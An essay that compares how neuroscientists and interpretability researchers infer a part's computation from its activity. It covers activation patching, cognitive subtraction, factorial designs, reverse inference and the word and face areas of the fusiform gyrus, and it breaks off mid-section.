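# What locating a function by its activity reveals about the computation performed

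## Locating a function and decomposing a task

Functional localisation is the search for the parts of a system that take part in something the system does, or that it needs in order to do it. Neurologists began this search in the nineteenth century by comparing patients' lost abilities with the damage to their brains. Scanners later let researchers observe healthy brains at work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain an artificial neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it, have since taken up the same search. They have a large advantage over neuroscientists because, with access to the network, they can read every internal value.

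A typical result in either field is that some part of the system has higher activation during a task. Activation is how strongly a brain region, neuron or network unit responds while the system handles an input. Higher activation alone does not show what the part contributes. A patch of cortex that responds when people read could be recognising letters or retrieving the sound of the word, and the scan might look the same in both cases. Choosing between these explanations requires a functional decomposition, which divides the task into the subtasks that the system carries out and states how they combine. It also requires knowing the computation that each part performs, which consists of its mapping from inputs to outputs and the steps that lead from one to the other.

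Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, find the same gap in research on brains and on networks, and divide it into smaller gaps. A part may hold information that the system never uses. Damage to a part may change behaviour without revealing the part's role. Even a full list of roles does not show how the parts depend on one another.

The definition of a computation should include its steps because different procedures can produce the same mapping. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the vision scientist Marr (1982) illustrated this by describing a cash register at three levels. The computational level covers what the machine does and why. It adds because addition fits our expectations about bills, such as that the order of the goods should not affect the total. The algorithmic level covers the representation and the procedure, such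 as Arabic numerals added from the right with a carry. The implementation level is the hardware. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same algorithm that the register carries out with transistors.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) places brain scanning and the main methods for intervening on networks at the implementation level. Most data in neuroscience and interpretability therefore concern implementation, while the questions are often about the algorithm. Marr advised "extreme caution" in inferring the algorithm from the implementation.

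### Decomposition and localisation as research strategies

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson gave the standard account of how scientists make the inference anyway. As Ylikoski summarises it in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, a researcher can take a system apart structurally, into its physical components, or functionally, into the operations that make up its task. Localisation, in Bechtel and Richardson's strict sense, is the hypothesis that a certain component carries out a certain operation. Forming that hypothesis takes more than an activation map, because the researcher also needs some division of the task into operations.

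Both strategies are heuristics, so they can fail. Both assume that the system is nearly decomposable, an idea Bechtel and Richardson took from Herbert Simon. This means that the properties of a subsystem's components depend more on what happens within the subsystem than on what passes between subsystems. If the system is not nearly decomposable, studying its parts one at a time will mislead.

Researchers have related the two strategies in different ways. Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, localised whole faculties directly, assigning each of 27, including verbal memory and destructiveness, to its own organ on the surface of the brain. He also believed that a stronger faculty had a larger organ and that the skull followed the brain's shape, so he felt skulls for bumps. His method was poor, but better measurement would not have removed the main difficulty. As Ylikoski points out,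 a successful direct localisation identifies what produces an effect but leaves open how. Researchers still have to answer that question for the smaller part they have identified.

Another approach is to decompose the task first, much as a programmer breaks a job into subroutines, and then look for where each part is carried out. Behaviour can test such a division before anyone looks inside the system. In the 1960s Saul Sternberg reasoned that if two changes to a task slow down separate steps, the delays should add up, and if they do not, the steps are not independent. But many divisions could accomplish the same task, so a functional analysis supplies only a possible explanation of a capacity, and the actual system may work differently. The philosopher Von Eckardt made this objection, which appears in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012).

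Bechtel and Richardson favoured a third course, in which researchers repeatedly use findings about location to revise their ideas about subtasks, and vice versa. In 1861 Paul Broca described a patient who had lost most of his speech after damage to the left frontal lobe, which suggested that language was located there. Carl Wernicke then described patients who spoke fluently but incoherently after damage further back, and in 1874 he proposed that language arises from several simpler processes in connected regions. The failure of the first localisation thus led to a better decomposition. Ylikoski even says that researchers can learn more from a failed localisation than from a successful one, because the failure shows that they divided the task wrongly or too coarsely.

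Vision research followed the same pattern in the 1980s. Monkeys with damage low in the temporal lobe could no longer recognise objects, while monkeys with damage to the parietal lobe could no longer use a landmark to choose a location. Mortimer Mishkin, Leslie Ungerleider and a colleague concluded from these lesions that the brain handles what an object is and where it is along separate routes. Psychologists and computer modellers adopted the idea afterwards. Later anatomical work complicated it by distinguishing 32 visual areas in the macaque, linked by nearly a third of all possible connections between them.

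Some critics doubt that the search will converge. Silberstein and Chemero argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both strategies. In *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, de Wit and Matheson (2022) collect evidence that the match between brain regions and functions changes. In one experiment, people in a scanner watched videos while looking for either vehicles or humans, and the tuning of almost every cortical region shifted towards the target. In another, native speakers of Chinese and of English did simple arithmetic equally well on the same numerals, but their patterns of activation differed markedly.

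These results are strong evidence against assigning each region one permanent function, but weaker evidence against a claim about what a region computes during one specified task. De Wit and Matheson themselves want to keep computational explanations, provided that these include the context.

### Two ways to tell whether a sum is even

Two hypothetical systems each take two digits from 0 to 9 and report whether their sum is even. System A adds the digits and then tests the sum. System B determines whether each digit is odd or even, then compares the two results and reports "even" if they match. Both systems give the same answer for all 100 possible inputs.

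Suppose systems A and B both pass their intermediate result through the same place, P, which has 38 units. In system A, two units stand for each possible sum from 0 to 18, and the pair for the current sum switches on. System B uses only four of the units, which stand for "first digit odd", "first digit even", and the same two options for the second digit. In both systems, exactly two units are on during every trial and none are on at rest, so an instrument that records the average activity of P gives identical readings for A and B.

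Silencing P does not distinguish the two systems either. The second stage then receives the same blank input for every pair of digits, so it always gives the same answer. Since 50 of the 100 pairs have an even sum, both systems drop to 50% correct. A researcher now knows that P is active during the task and that the task depends on it, but not whether the machine ever adds.

The difference lies in which inputs leave P in the same state.

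| Digits | State of P in system A | State of P in system B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | sum is 8 | odd, odd |
| 2 and 6 | sum is 8 | even, even |
| 1 and 1 | sum is 2 | odd, odd |

System A treats 3+5 and 2+6 as the same case and 1+1 as a different one. System B groups 3+5 with 1+1. Comparing the detailed states of P, rather than their average, shows which grouping the machine uses.

Swapping an intermediate value gives a second test. Suppose we run the machine on 2 and 6 and record the state of P. We then run it on 3 and 5, but before the second stage reads P, we overwrite the units for the first digit's parity with their recorded values. In system B, P now holds "even, odd", and the machine outputs "odd", although the correct answer to both problems is "even". In system A, the same operation changes nothing, because P is in the same state for both problems.

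Copying the whole of P cannot distinguish A from B, because the full state of P fixes the answer in both systems. Copying it from 2+6 leaves the answer at "even" in both, and copying it from 3+4 changes the answer to "odd" in both. Telling the systems apart requires copying only part of P, which means guessing that the machine stores two parities separately and having some idea of where it stores them.

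Mistakes can also help tell the two systems apart. If carrying is the hard part of addition, system A should make more mistakes on 8+7 than on 3+2, but system B should not. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio applied this general kind of evidence to their own work. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, but they kept their theory of what the matching had to achieve.

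### What a brain scanner measures

The two main scanning methods in the study of cognition, positron emission tomography (PET) and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), measure something closer to the average activity of P than to its detailed state. Both track the blood supply. PET follows a radioactive tracer in the bloodstream, while fMRI uses a magnetic difference between blood with and without oxygen. According to *Assessment of brainstem function and haemodynamics by MRI*, active tissue receives more extra blood than it needs for the extra oxygen it uses. Oxygen-poor blood weakens the magnetic signal, so the signal rises as the concentration of that blood falls.

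Each fMRI reading covers a block of tissue called a voxel. The neurophysiologist Logothetis, in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, looked through 300 highly cited studies and found an average voxel of 55 cubic millimetres. At the density he gives, 20,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, that makes 1.1 to 1.65 million neurons. (He prints 5.5 million, which does not fit his own density; the "million or so" in Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* does.)

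Averaging is one difficulty. Another is that the signal reflects a region's input and internal processing more than its output. Logothetis describes recordings from monkeys in which the blood response stayed at full strength where the neurons had stopped firing. In cats with one deaf ear, a high tone sends purely inhibitory input to a band of tissue in the brainstem, and that tissue uses more energy as its firing drops. A bright spot on a map can therefore be a place where inhibition is reducing firing.

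In December 2025, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues raised a broader challenge in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*. They reported that in roughly 40% of the voxels with a significant response, the fMRI signal and oxygen use moved in opposite directions. Much of this now looks like noise, because a reanalysis of the same data found no statistically reliable change in oxygen use in 77.2% of those voxels. Where the signal had risen, oxygen use reliably rose in 26% of voxels and fell in 0.4%. Where the signal had fallen, oxygen use reliably fell in only 1.7% and rose in 14.6%, so a rise in signal is safer to interpret than a fall.

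Researchers usually compute a contrast by subtracting the activation in a control condition from the activation in the task of interest. This assumes pure insertion, meaning that adding a mental step leaves the other steps unchanged. Another design, which comes closer to the test of same and different states, uses the fact that the signal usually weakens when a stimulus repeats. Researchers could show 3+5 until the response drops, then show 2+6. The signal should stay low if the region treats the two alike, as system A does, and recover if it distinguishes them. Logothetis warns that a region may merely inherit this pattern from another region that sends it input.

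Better scanners would make these maps more precise but would not show which subtasks make up a mental capacity. Logothetis writes that finding the right division "is not a neuroimaging problem but a cognitive one".

### The parts of a neural network

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit computes its activation by multiplying the numbers it receives by weights, adding the products and applying a simple function to the total. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good.

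Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it in two stages. First, several attention heads copy information from some positions to others. Then an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small network of ordinary units) processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

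An attention head or MLP block is a distinct unit in a network's code, but not necessarily a functional part. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), neurons, parameters and attention heads often don't correspond to meaningful roles, and how best to divide a network remains an open problem. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, also finds single neurons too small to explain much in isolation and looks to larger patterns and circuits. Interpretability researchers therefore know every connection in a network but, like neuroscientists, still have to work out how to divide it into functional parts.

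### Activity, removal and substitution

Researchers can draw on three kinds of evidence, which differ in what the experimenter does to the system. In the first, the experimenter leaves the system alone and records which activity changes with the task. If the recordings are detailed enough, a classifier can also be trained to read information out of a part, such as the category of a picture someone is viewing. Successful decoding shows that the information is there, but not that the system uses it. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which many areas carried the category of an object, but activity in only some of them predicted how people categorised it. They also cite studies of language models that encode grammatical properties their task doesn't require.

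Ablation, or removing a part, tests whether the system needs it. In brains, researchers do this by lesioning the part or temporarily silencing it. In a network, they overwrite the part's activation, usually with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Zero is not necessarily a neutral value for later layers, so zeroing an activation may put the network in a state it never otherwise enters. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) warns that we learn little about the circuit when a behaviour breaks for that reason.

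The rest of the system also reacts when a part is lost. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, in which silencing a certain song region disrupts singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The immediate failure came partly from the sudden disruption of downstream circuits. In language models, later components can partly make up for an ablated attention head, which makes the head look less important than it was.

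Substitution replaces a part's state with one that the experimenter has chosen. For networks the method is activation patching, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". One first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. Then one runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites a single component with its saved value, and checks how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each component gives a map of where the difference between the landmarks matters. (Usage varies: in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), patching counts as one type of ablation.)

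The pair of prompts determines which components the map shows. If the saved run used an Italian translation of "The Colosseum is in", patching would pick out components that track the language. It would miss components that respond the same way to both prompts, however much the model relies on them.

The direction of copying also matters. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the part is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give very different results. If an output needs both A and B, restoring only one does not bring the output back, but corrupting either one breaks it. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either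 one brings the output back, but corrupting only one does not break it. An experimenter who copies in only one direction can therefore miss parts that matter.

Even a clean patching result doesn't establish what a part does. Suppose that copying one MLP block's output turns "Rome" into "Paris". The block may look up the city, or it may pass on the identity of the landmark to a later block that looks up the city. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation in advance and predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged. If the block looks up the city, later components should receive the city in its output. If it passes on the landmark, they should receive only the landmark from it, and the city should appear further on. The swap of a single parity was a test of this kind, and causal abstraction is the formal theory of such tests.

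## Reading words: what subtracting brain images assumes

By the 1980s psychologists had detailed theories of how people read single words. A reader has to identify the letters, find the word's sound and meaning, and plan the mouth movements. In 1988 Steven Petersen, Michael Posner, Marcus Raichle and two colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis used PET to look for these steps in the brains of healthy volunteers. Many later imaging studies copied their method.

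### Four tasks and three subtractions

The volunteers looked at a mark on a screen, looked at it while nouns appeared, read the nouns aloud, and finally said a verb to go with each noun, such as "eat" for "cake". Each task added to the demands of the previous one. Raichle writes in *Behind the scenes of functional brain imaging* that the tracer, radioactive water, loses half its activity in about two minutes and a measurement takes less than a minute, so researchers can scan the same person many times. The team subtracted the image for each task from the image for the next one.

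| Subtraction | What the team assigned to the difference | Where activity rose |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing nouns minus looking at the mark | Visual processing and the word's visual form | Visual cortex, at the back of the brain |
| Reading aloud minus seeing nouns | Planning and producing speech | Motor and premotor cortex |
| Saying a verb minus reading aloud | Linking meanings and selecting a response | Left frontal cortex and the anterior cingulate, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes |

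The team ran the same series with spoken nouns. Merely hearing nouns activated different areas from seeing them, a result Petersen, Fox and colleagues also reported in *Positron emission tomographic studies of the processing of single words*. The verb task raised activity in left frontal cortex for both spoken and written nouns.

Printed nouns did not activate the region near the back of the temporal lobe that responded to spoken nouns. The team concluded that several routes run in parallel, contrary to one long-standing view that readers must turn print into sound before they can reach the meaning. The absence of activation is weak evidence, because PET can miss a small or brief response.

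The team took the division into steps from psychology and used the scans to locate each step. *Localization of cognitive operations in the human brain* (1988), which draws on the same word-reading work, begins with the thesis that the brain localises "mental operations of the kind posited by cognitive theories". If the verb task had activated the parietal lobe instead of the frontal lobe, the team could have placed the linking of meanings there, and the table would have been just as orderly. Other results would have counted against the division. For instance, if the verb task had activated different areas for seen and heard nouns, it would have been harder to argue that both versions added the same step. But the design could not show whether "linking meanings" was one step or several.

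The 1988 subtraction included both finding candidate verbs and choosing between them. In 1997 Sharon Thompson-Schill and colleagues compared nouns that have one obvious verb, such as "scissors", with nouns that have several competing verbs, such as "rope". They found more left frontal activity when there was more competition. People have to retrieve a meaning in both cases, so the region may contribute more to choosing between candidates than to finding them.

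With practice on the same nouns, people get faster at the verb task, and the activity moves from left frontal areas to cortex in and around the Sylvian fissure, the deep groove above the temporal lobe. *The effects of practice on the functional anatomy of task performance* (1998) interprets this as a change from regions that handle a new task to regions that may store the learned associations. On that reading, a beginner searches for a verb and a practised person recalls one, so they can give the same answer by different procedures. An activation map for "producing a verb" therefore depends on how much the person has practised the task.

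### Donders and pure insertion

The subtraction method is 120 years older than the word study. In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders timed people as they responded to a light, and again when they had to respond to a particular colour of light. Raichle gives the difference as about 50 milliseconds, which Donders took as the time needed to tell colours apart. Posner (2005) explains in *Timing the Brain* that Donders also added a choice between two responses and subtracted again to find how long the choice took.

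Both subtractions rely on pure insertion. Psychologists objected that the old steps might change: pressing a key, for instance, might itself take longer after a harder decision. The same problem arises with images. Shulman and Rothman (2019), in *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies*, write out the assumption for a single voxel: its activity is a baseline plus a fixed contribution from each mental process. For the last step of the word study, this gives:

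(baseline + seeing + speaking + finding a verb) − (baseline + seeing + speaking) = finding a verb

The shared terms cancel only if they have the same values in both tasks. If people look at a noun more carefully when they have to think of a verb for it, the extra visual activity stays in the result, and the map shows it as part of finding a verb. Small changes in the baseline can matter because, as Shulman and Rothman note, the baseline is generally about ten times as large as the increments. With a baseline of 100 and an increment of 10, a 5% shift in the baseline changes the measured effect by half.

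Raichle replied that imaging resolves the old objection. Donders could measure only a total time, but a scan shows activity in each area, so a researcher can check whether adding a step disturbs the others. This reply only partly succeeds. In the word study, the check showed that the insertion was not pure, because some areas that were active during simpler tasks became inactive when people had to produce verbs. The check also cannot catch every failure, since an old process that works harder produces the same kind of increase as a new process.

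### Testing for interactions

Karl Friston and colleagues challenged the assumption in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996). They argued that adding a step to a task also adds whatever the brain does to combine it with the existing steps, and that subtraction cannot separate the two. They proposed using a factorial design instead, in which the experimenter varies two things independently and measures every combination.

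Friston and Price (2001) describe the experiment in *Dynamic representations and generative models of brain function*. Six people were each scanned 12 times with PET while they viewed coloured objects or coloured shapes that depicted nothing. In half the conditions they just said "yes", and in the others they named the object or the shape's colour. The design thus crosses object recognition with name retrieval.

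The following invented figures show how two regions might respond.

| | Say "yes" | Name it |
|---|---|---|
| Region 1, shapes | 50 | 53 |
| Region 1, objects | 54 | 57 |
| Region 2, shapes | 50 | 50 |
| Region 2, objects | 50 | 56 |

The interaction is a difference between two differences:

(object named − shape named) − (object "yes" − shape "yes")

In region 1 this is (57 − 53) − (54 − 50) = 0. Objects add 4 and naming adds 3, whatever else the person is doing, as pure insertion requires. In region 2 it is (56 − 50) − (50 − 50) = 6. A researcher who used only objects would subtract "yes" from naming, find increases of 3 and 6, and conclude that both regions retrieve names. That conclusion is too simple for region 2, because retrieving the name of a shape's colour does not change the region's activity.

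Friston and colleagues found the pattern of region 2 in the left inferior temporal cortex, on the lower side of the brain. Objects raised its activity only when people had to name them. The evidence for this region is thin, because the study had six participants and the published map used a threshold that about one voxel in twenty would pass by chance. Colours also have fewer common names than objects and may be easier to name, which could explain the result. The general objection doesn't depend on this result. Anyone who relies on a subtraction needs a reason to think the interaction is close to zero, and a two-condition experiment cannot provide one.

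Factorial designs can also support a division into steps. Posner describes a study by Stanislas Dehaene in which people judged whether a number was above or below five. Dehaene varied how the number was written, how far it was from five, and which hand gave the answer. The delays caused by these changes were additive, which by Sternberg's reasoning suggests separate steps for reading the number, comparing it and responding. The effect of each change also had its own timing and distribution in electrical recordings from the scalp.

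In *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), Friston and Price looked back on their "first misconception", that one could assign an activation to the added process. Factorial designs were standard in their field by then. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on measuring brain activity with light, still presents subtraction as a useful starting point.

### The visual word form area

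Subtracting brain activity while people look at a mark from activity while they see nouns leaves the activity involved in everything from detecting edges to recognising a word. To narrow this down, researchers compared real words with pseudowords (invented words that follow English spelling rules), nonsense strings of letters, and shapes resembling letters. *Activation of extrastriate and frontal cortical areas by visual words* (1990) reports that certain visual areas in the left hemisphere responded to words and pseudowords but not to the nonsense strings or the letter-like shapes. These areas therefore distinguish inputs by whether their letter sequences are permitted in English, which people have to learn.

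In 2000 Laurent Cohen, Dehaene and colleagues drew attention to a different patch, in the left fusiform gyrus on the underside of the brain. It responded to words whether they appeared to the left or right of where people were looking. Cohen and Dehaene named it the visual word form area and proposed that it computes the identity and order of the letters, regardless of their position, size or typeface.

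This is a claim about which inputs the area treats as the same, so repetition experiments can test it. In 2001 Dehaene and colleagues flashed a word too briefly for people to notice, then showed a visible word. The area responded less when the two words were the same, even if one was in capitals and the other in lower case. This supports the claim that the area represents letters abstractly, although Logothetis's warning about inherited effects also applies.

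A 2009 experiment by Laurie Glezer and colleagues went further by changing one letter at a time. Changing a single letter in a real word brought the response back as fully as showing an entirely different word. With pseudowords, the response recovered gradually as more letters changed. We would expect this if groups of neurons in the area were tuned to whole familiar words, and it is harder to explain if they detected only letters and short combinations of letters. The original contrast between words and other stimuli fits both possibilities equally well.

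Cathy Price and Joseph Devlin objected to the name in *The myth of the visual word form area* (2003). The region also responds when people name pictures or colours, repeat words they hear, or read Braille by touch. They argued that if it performs one operation in all these tasks, that operation cannot be recognising visual word forms. They added that no known patient had both damage confined to the region and a deficit confined to recognising written words.

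In 2006, Raphaël Gaillard, Cohen and colleagues described a patient who read slowly, letter by letter, after surgeons treating epilepsy removed a small piece of cortex near the area. The patient could still recognise objects and faces. This is good evidence that reading depends on tissue around that spot, but it does not show what the tissue computes. Surgery can also cut the fibres that carry visual information elsewhere.

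Some of the disagreement came from averaging over people whose word areas lie in slightly different places. In a study reported in late 2024, Jin Li, Kelly Hiersche and Zeynep Saygin used a functional localiser to find the area separately in each participant. The area responded moderately to other pictures but much more to written words. Unlike neighbouring areas for other visual categories, it also responded to spoken language, but less than to the other pictures. Price and Devlin were therefore right that the area does more than respond to print, but it does respond most strongly to print.

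Research since then has continued to link the area to reading skill. Jamie Mitchell, Jason Yeatman and colleagues reported in 2025 that it is often small or absent in children with dyslexia. This association doesn't show which of the proposed computations is missing in these children, or how far a small area causes poor reading rather than resulting from it.

An experiment on four stroke patients suggests that a region's response to words also depends on distant regions. The patients, described by Friston and Price, had damage to Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, and difficulty speaking. They viewed letter strings and pressed a key when a string contained a tall letter, such as "h" or "k", which they could do normally. A region at the back of the left inferior temporal lobe, undamaged in the patients, responded more to words than to strings of consonants in every healthy participant.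 In all four patients, it responded more to the consonants. A map of the region's usual preference therefore describes the region together with the inputs it receives from elsewhere.

### One operation or several

Price and Friston proposed in 2005 that researchers look for a single operation behind all of a region's activations. For the fusiform region they suggested "sensorimotor integration", which roughly means linking what people perceive to the response they make. This label covers reading, picture naming and Braille, but also a great deal else. It does not predict, for example, that changing one letter should have different effects in words and pseudowords. Klein, in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*, argues more generally that labels abstract enough to cover everything a region does are unlikely to be of interest in a theory of cognition.

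Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, try to make the search systematic by starting with a region and asking which of many tasks activate it. Databases such as BrainMap record where activations occurred in thousands of published studies and which tasks produced them. A researcher can count a region's activations for each kind of task, correcting for how often that kind of task appears in the database and how often the region is active overall.

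For one part of the left premotor cortex, the profile included remembering past events, imagining scenes and deceiving someone. Genon and colleagues suggest that all three require the person to detach from the present place, time or point of view. They speculate that the region actually processes sequences in order to make predictions. A psychologist who began with a list of mental faculties would have had little reason to group these tasks. Tasks with no known component in common often activate the same areas, and Genon and colleagues see this as a reason to build the list of mental operations by starting from the brain.

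Profiling has the weaknesses of the experiments it combines. If harder tasks make people stare more intently, a region involved in controlling gaze will seem to take part in all of them. Statistical choices also affect the results, and two groups have drawn conflicting conclusions about the anterior cingulate from this kind of evidence. Genon and colleagues accept that a profile cannot separate a region's essential contribution from side effects such as changes in gaze, and they treat the operation they infer from it as a hypothesis for further experiments.

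The philosopher Daniel Burnston doubts that there is one operation to find. His main example is area MT, which researchers long described as the brain's motion area but which also carries information about depth. His view, called contextualism, is that a statement about what a region does should include the conditions under which the region does it. According to Michael Anderson's theory of neural reuse, evolution and learning put existing regions to new uses, so a region takes part in many tasks, and tasks differ mostly in how they combine regions. Reading is an obvious candidate for such reuse, since writing is too recent for a dedicated brain area to have evolved.

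Anderson's theory is compatible with a stable operation in each region, because a part can do the same thing in many different combinations. Burnston's contextualism is less compatible with one. In the stroke patients, the same tissue changed its preference, which fits Burnston's theory, but a fixed operation also gives different outputs when its inputs change, as an adding machine does when it receives different digits. New tasks would provide better evidence. If a region has one operation, someone who knows the operation and the inputs should be able to predict the region's response to a task outside the original profile. If those predictions keep failing, and succeed only after the researcher adds the context, contextualism gains support.

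### From an active region to a mental process

Because a region has many uses, it is also risky to infer a mental process from its activation. *Three Research Strategies of Neuroscience and the Future of Legal Imaging Evidence* notes that a subtraction may show that a certain process activates a region, but not that the process is taking place whenever the region is active. Researchers call the step from activity back to process reverse inference. For example, someone might see left frontal activity during a moral judgement and conclude that people were silently talking to themselves.

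Russell Poldrack showed in 2006 how to calculate the strength of such an inference with Bayes' rule. If L means that the task involves language and A means that the region is active, then:

P(L given A) = P(A given L) × P(L) ÷ [P(A given L) × P(L) + P(A given not L) × P(not L)]

Poldrack took the probabilities for Broca's area from comparisons in the BrainMap database.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
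|---|---|---|
| Broca's area active | 166 | 199 |
| Broca's area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

Broca's area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 other comparisons (8.5%), so activity there is about 2.3 times as likely when the task involves language. A researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance that a task involves language should raise that to 69% after seeing activity in Broca's area, which is a modest gain for one of the best-known localisations in neuroscience. A researcher who starts at 10% should end at only 20%.

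These numbers depend on which experiments scientists chose to run and how the database labels them, and some of the "other" tasks may have involved silent speech. But the calculation shows that a reverse inference is strong only when the process reliably activates the region and other processes rarely do. A smaller and more selective region can support a better inference. Even then, we can conclude only that a broad kind of process, such as language, took place, not how the region carries it out.

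### Can imaging decide between theories?

In 2006 the psychologist Max Coltheart claimed that no brain imaging result had yet distinguished between competing psychological theories, though he left open that one might in future. Page argues in *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?* that finding different brain activity for different tasks does not favour any serious theory of cognition over another, because they all accept that cognition happens somewhere in the brain. For example, two theories of reading can disagree about whether people sound out familiar words without either predicting where in the brain they would do it.

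Richard Henson replied to Coltheart that imaging can show that two tasks differ in kind, even if nobody knows what the active regions do. He argued that if two conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of activity, at least one mental function must differ between them. John Jonides and colleagues also replied, citing cases in which they thought imaging had informed psychological theory, including some where it distinguished one process from another.

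Recognition memory is the clearest case for Henson's argument. Someone who recognises a face may recall where they met the person, or may only sense that they have seen the face before. Psychologists call the first recollection and the second familiarity. On one theory these are two processes, while on another familiarity is a weaker form of recollection. Genon and colleagues cite the distinct patterns of brain activity for each to support the two-process theory.

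How strongly imaging counts against the single-process theory depends on the pattern of activity. If one region is more active during recollection and another during familiarity, the theory could still be true, because activity could rise with the strength of the memory in one region and fall in the other. The theory has more difficulty explaining a result in which one region's activity follows the order new, familiar, recollected faces, but another region responds most to familiar faces. Its defenders would then have to say that the second region responds most to memories of medium strength. Imaging can thus make a theory harder to defend, as most evidence in psychology does.

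Henson's rule also assumes that the same function uses the same regions, at least within one experiment. Reading may be a counterexample. Friston and Price compared a patient who had damage to the left putamen, insula and parietal cortex with two patients who each had damage to only one of these. Only the patient with damage to all three could not read normally. They inferred that either of two pathways is enough for reading. If people switch between two pathways that do the same job, different activations will suggest a difference in function when only the location differs.

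Few researchers have used scanners for the kind of test that Coltheart had in mind. Shulman and Rothman cite a survey of fMRI studies published from 2007 to 2011, in which 11% tested a theory of cognition and the rest only tried to locate processes that the researchers assumed existed. Shulman and Rothman would abandon the assumed processes and relate brain activity directly to behaviour. This would avoid building a wrong list of steps into the experiment, but a correlation between brain activity and producing verbs would still not explain how a reader gets from "cake" to "eat".

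## The fusiform face area: from a face-selective region to a code for faces

Faces, like written words, strongly activate a small part of the fusiform gyrus. Neuroscientists have studied the face region for almost thirty years. In monkeys, which have similar regions, they have developed an equation that predicts how strongly a single cell will fire when the animal sees a given face.

### Finding the region

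PET studies in the early 1990s found activity in the fusiform gyrus while people looked at faces. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, used fMRI to test whether any of this activity was specific to faces. In 12 of 15 people they found a patch that responded significantly more to faces than to assorted common objects.

Faces differ from objects in many ways, though. They have typical patterns of light and dark, they belong to living things, they attract attention, and people usually care which face they are looking at. The team therefore measured the same patch in further comparisons, in groups of five people.

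| Comparison | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Intact faces and scrambled two-tone faces | The patch responds to simple visual features |
| Faces and houses, both from the front | It responds to any set of similar things |
| Faces with the hair hidden and hands | It responds to any part of a human or animal |
| Matching each face, or each hand, with the one before | It responds when people attend closely or make fine distinctions |

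The patch responded more to faces every time. Kanwisher and colleagues concluded that it was selectively involved in perceiving faces, and named it the fusiform face area. The name describes what the region responds to most but not which operation it performs, since perceiving a face includes both detecting it and working out whose it is.

### The dispute over functional localisers

Kanwisher and colleagues located the patch in each person before testing it. The first step, called a functional localiser, is a short scan with a standard contrast, here faces against objects. It identifies the region so that later experiments can measure its response to something else.

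*Divide and conquer* (Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher, 2006) defended locating a brain region by its activity in each person, comparing this to how oceanographers find the Gulf Stream. The current shifts by up to a hundred kilometres, so oceanographers locate it by its temperature before they take samples. The face area, like the word area, varies in position from person to person. When researchers define it by averaging across a group, they include neighbouring tissue, and the measured preference for faces shrinks.

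Localisers also have statistical advantages. A researcher who tests a few chosen regions runs a much smaller risk of false positives than one who tests tens of thousands of voxels. Saxe and colleagues found that 49% of 1,705 imaging articles reported only uncorrected statistics. Localisers also use separate data to select a region and to test it. Without that separation, a researcher might pick the voxel with the largest effect and then report the size of that effect, which chance has probably inflated.

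Karl Friston and colleagues criticised the practice in the same year. They objected that a researcher who looks at one region cannot tell whether an effect is specific to it, and that averaging over the region treats all its neurons as alike. They also argued that a factorial design makes a separate localiser unnecessary, because it can vary faces and objects along with the other factors of interest. Saxe and colleagues replied that researchers can compare several localised regions and test for differences within a region. They accepted that factorial designs are the best way to measure interactions, but preferred to combine them with an independent localiser so that the same data would not both define the region and measure its main effect.

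The defence succeeds on where to measure, but the objection about averaging matters more when asking what the region computes. Some early studies found that the fusiform face area also responded strongly to headless bodies. Scans with voxels about a ninth of the usual volume then separated two adjacent regions, one selective for faces and the other for bodies. The localiser had found the right place, but averaging had mixed the responses of the two regions. Saxe and colleagues themselves accepted that even a stable response profile may not reflect a single elementary computation.

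### Detection, identification or expertise

At least three accounts fitted the original contrast. The region might detect faces, separating them from everything else. It might extract the information that distinguishes one face from another. Or, as the psychologist Isabel Gauthier and her colleagues proposed, it might distinguish similar members of any category in which the viewer is an expert, which for almost everyone includes faces.

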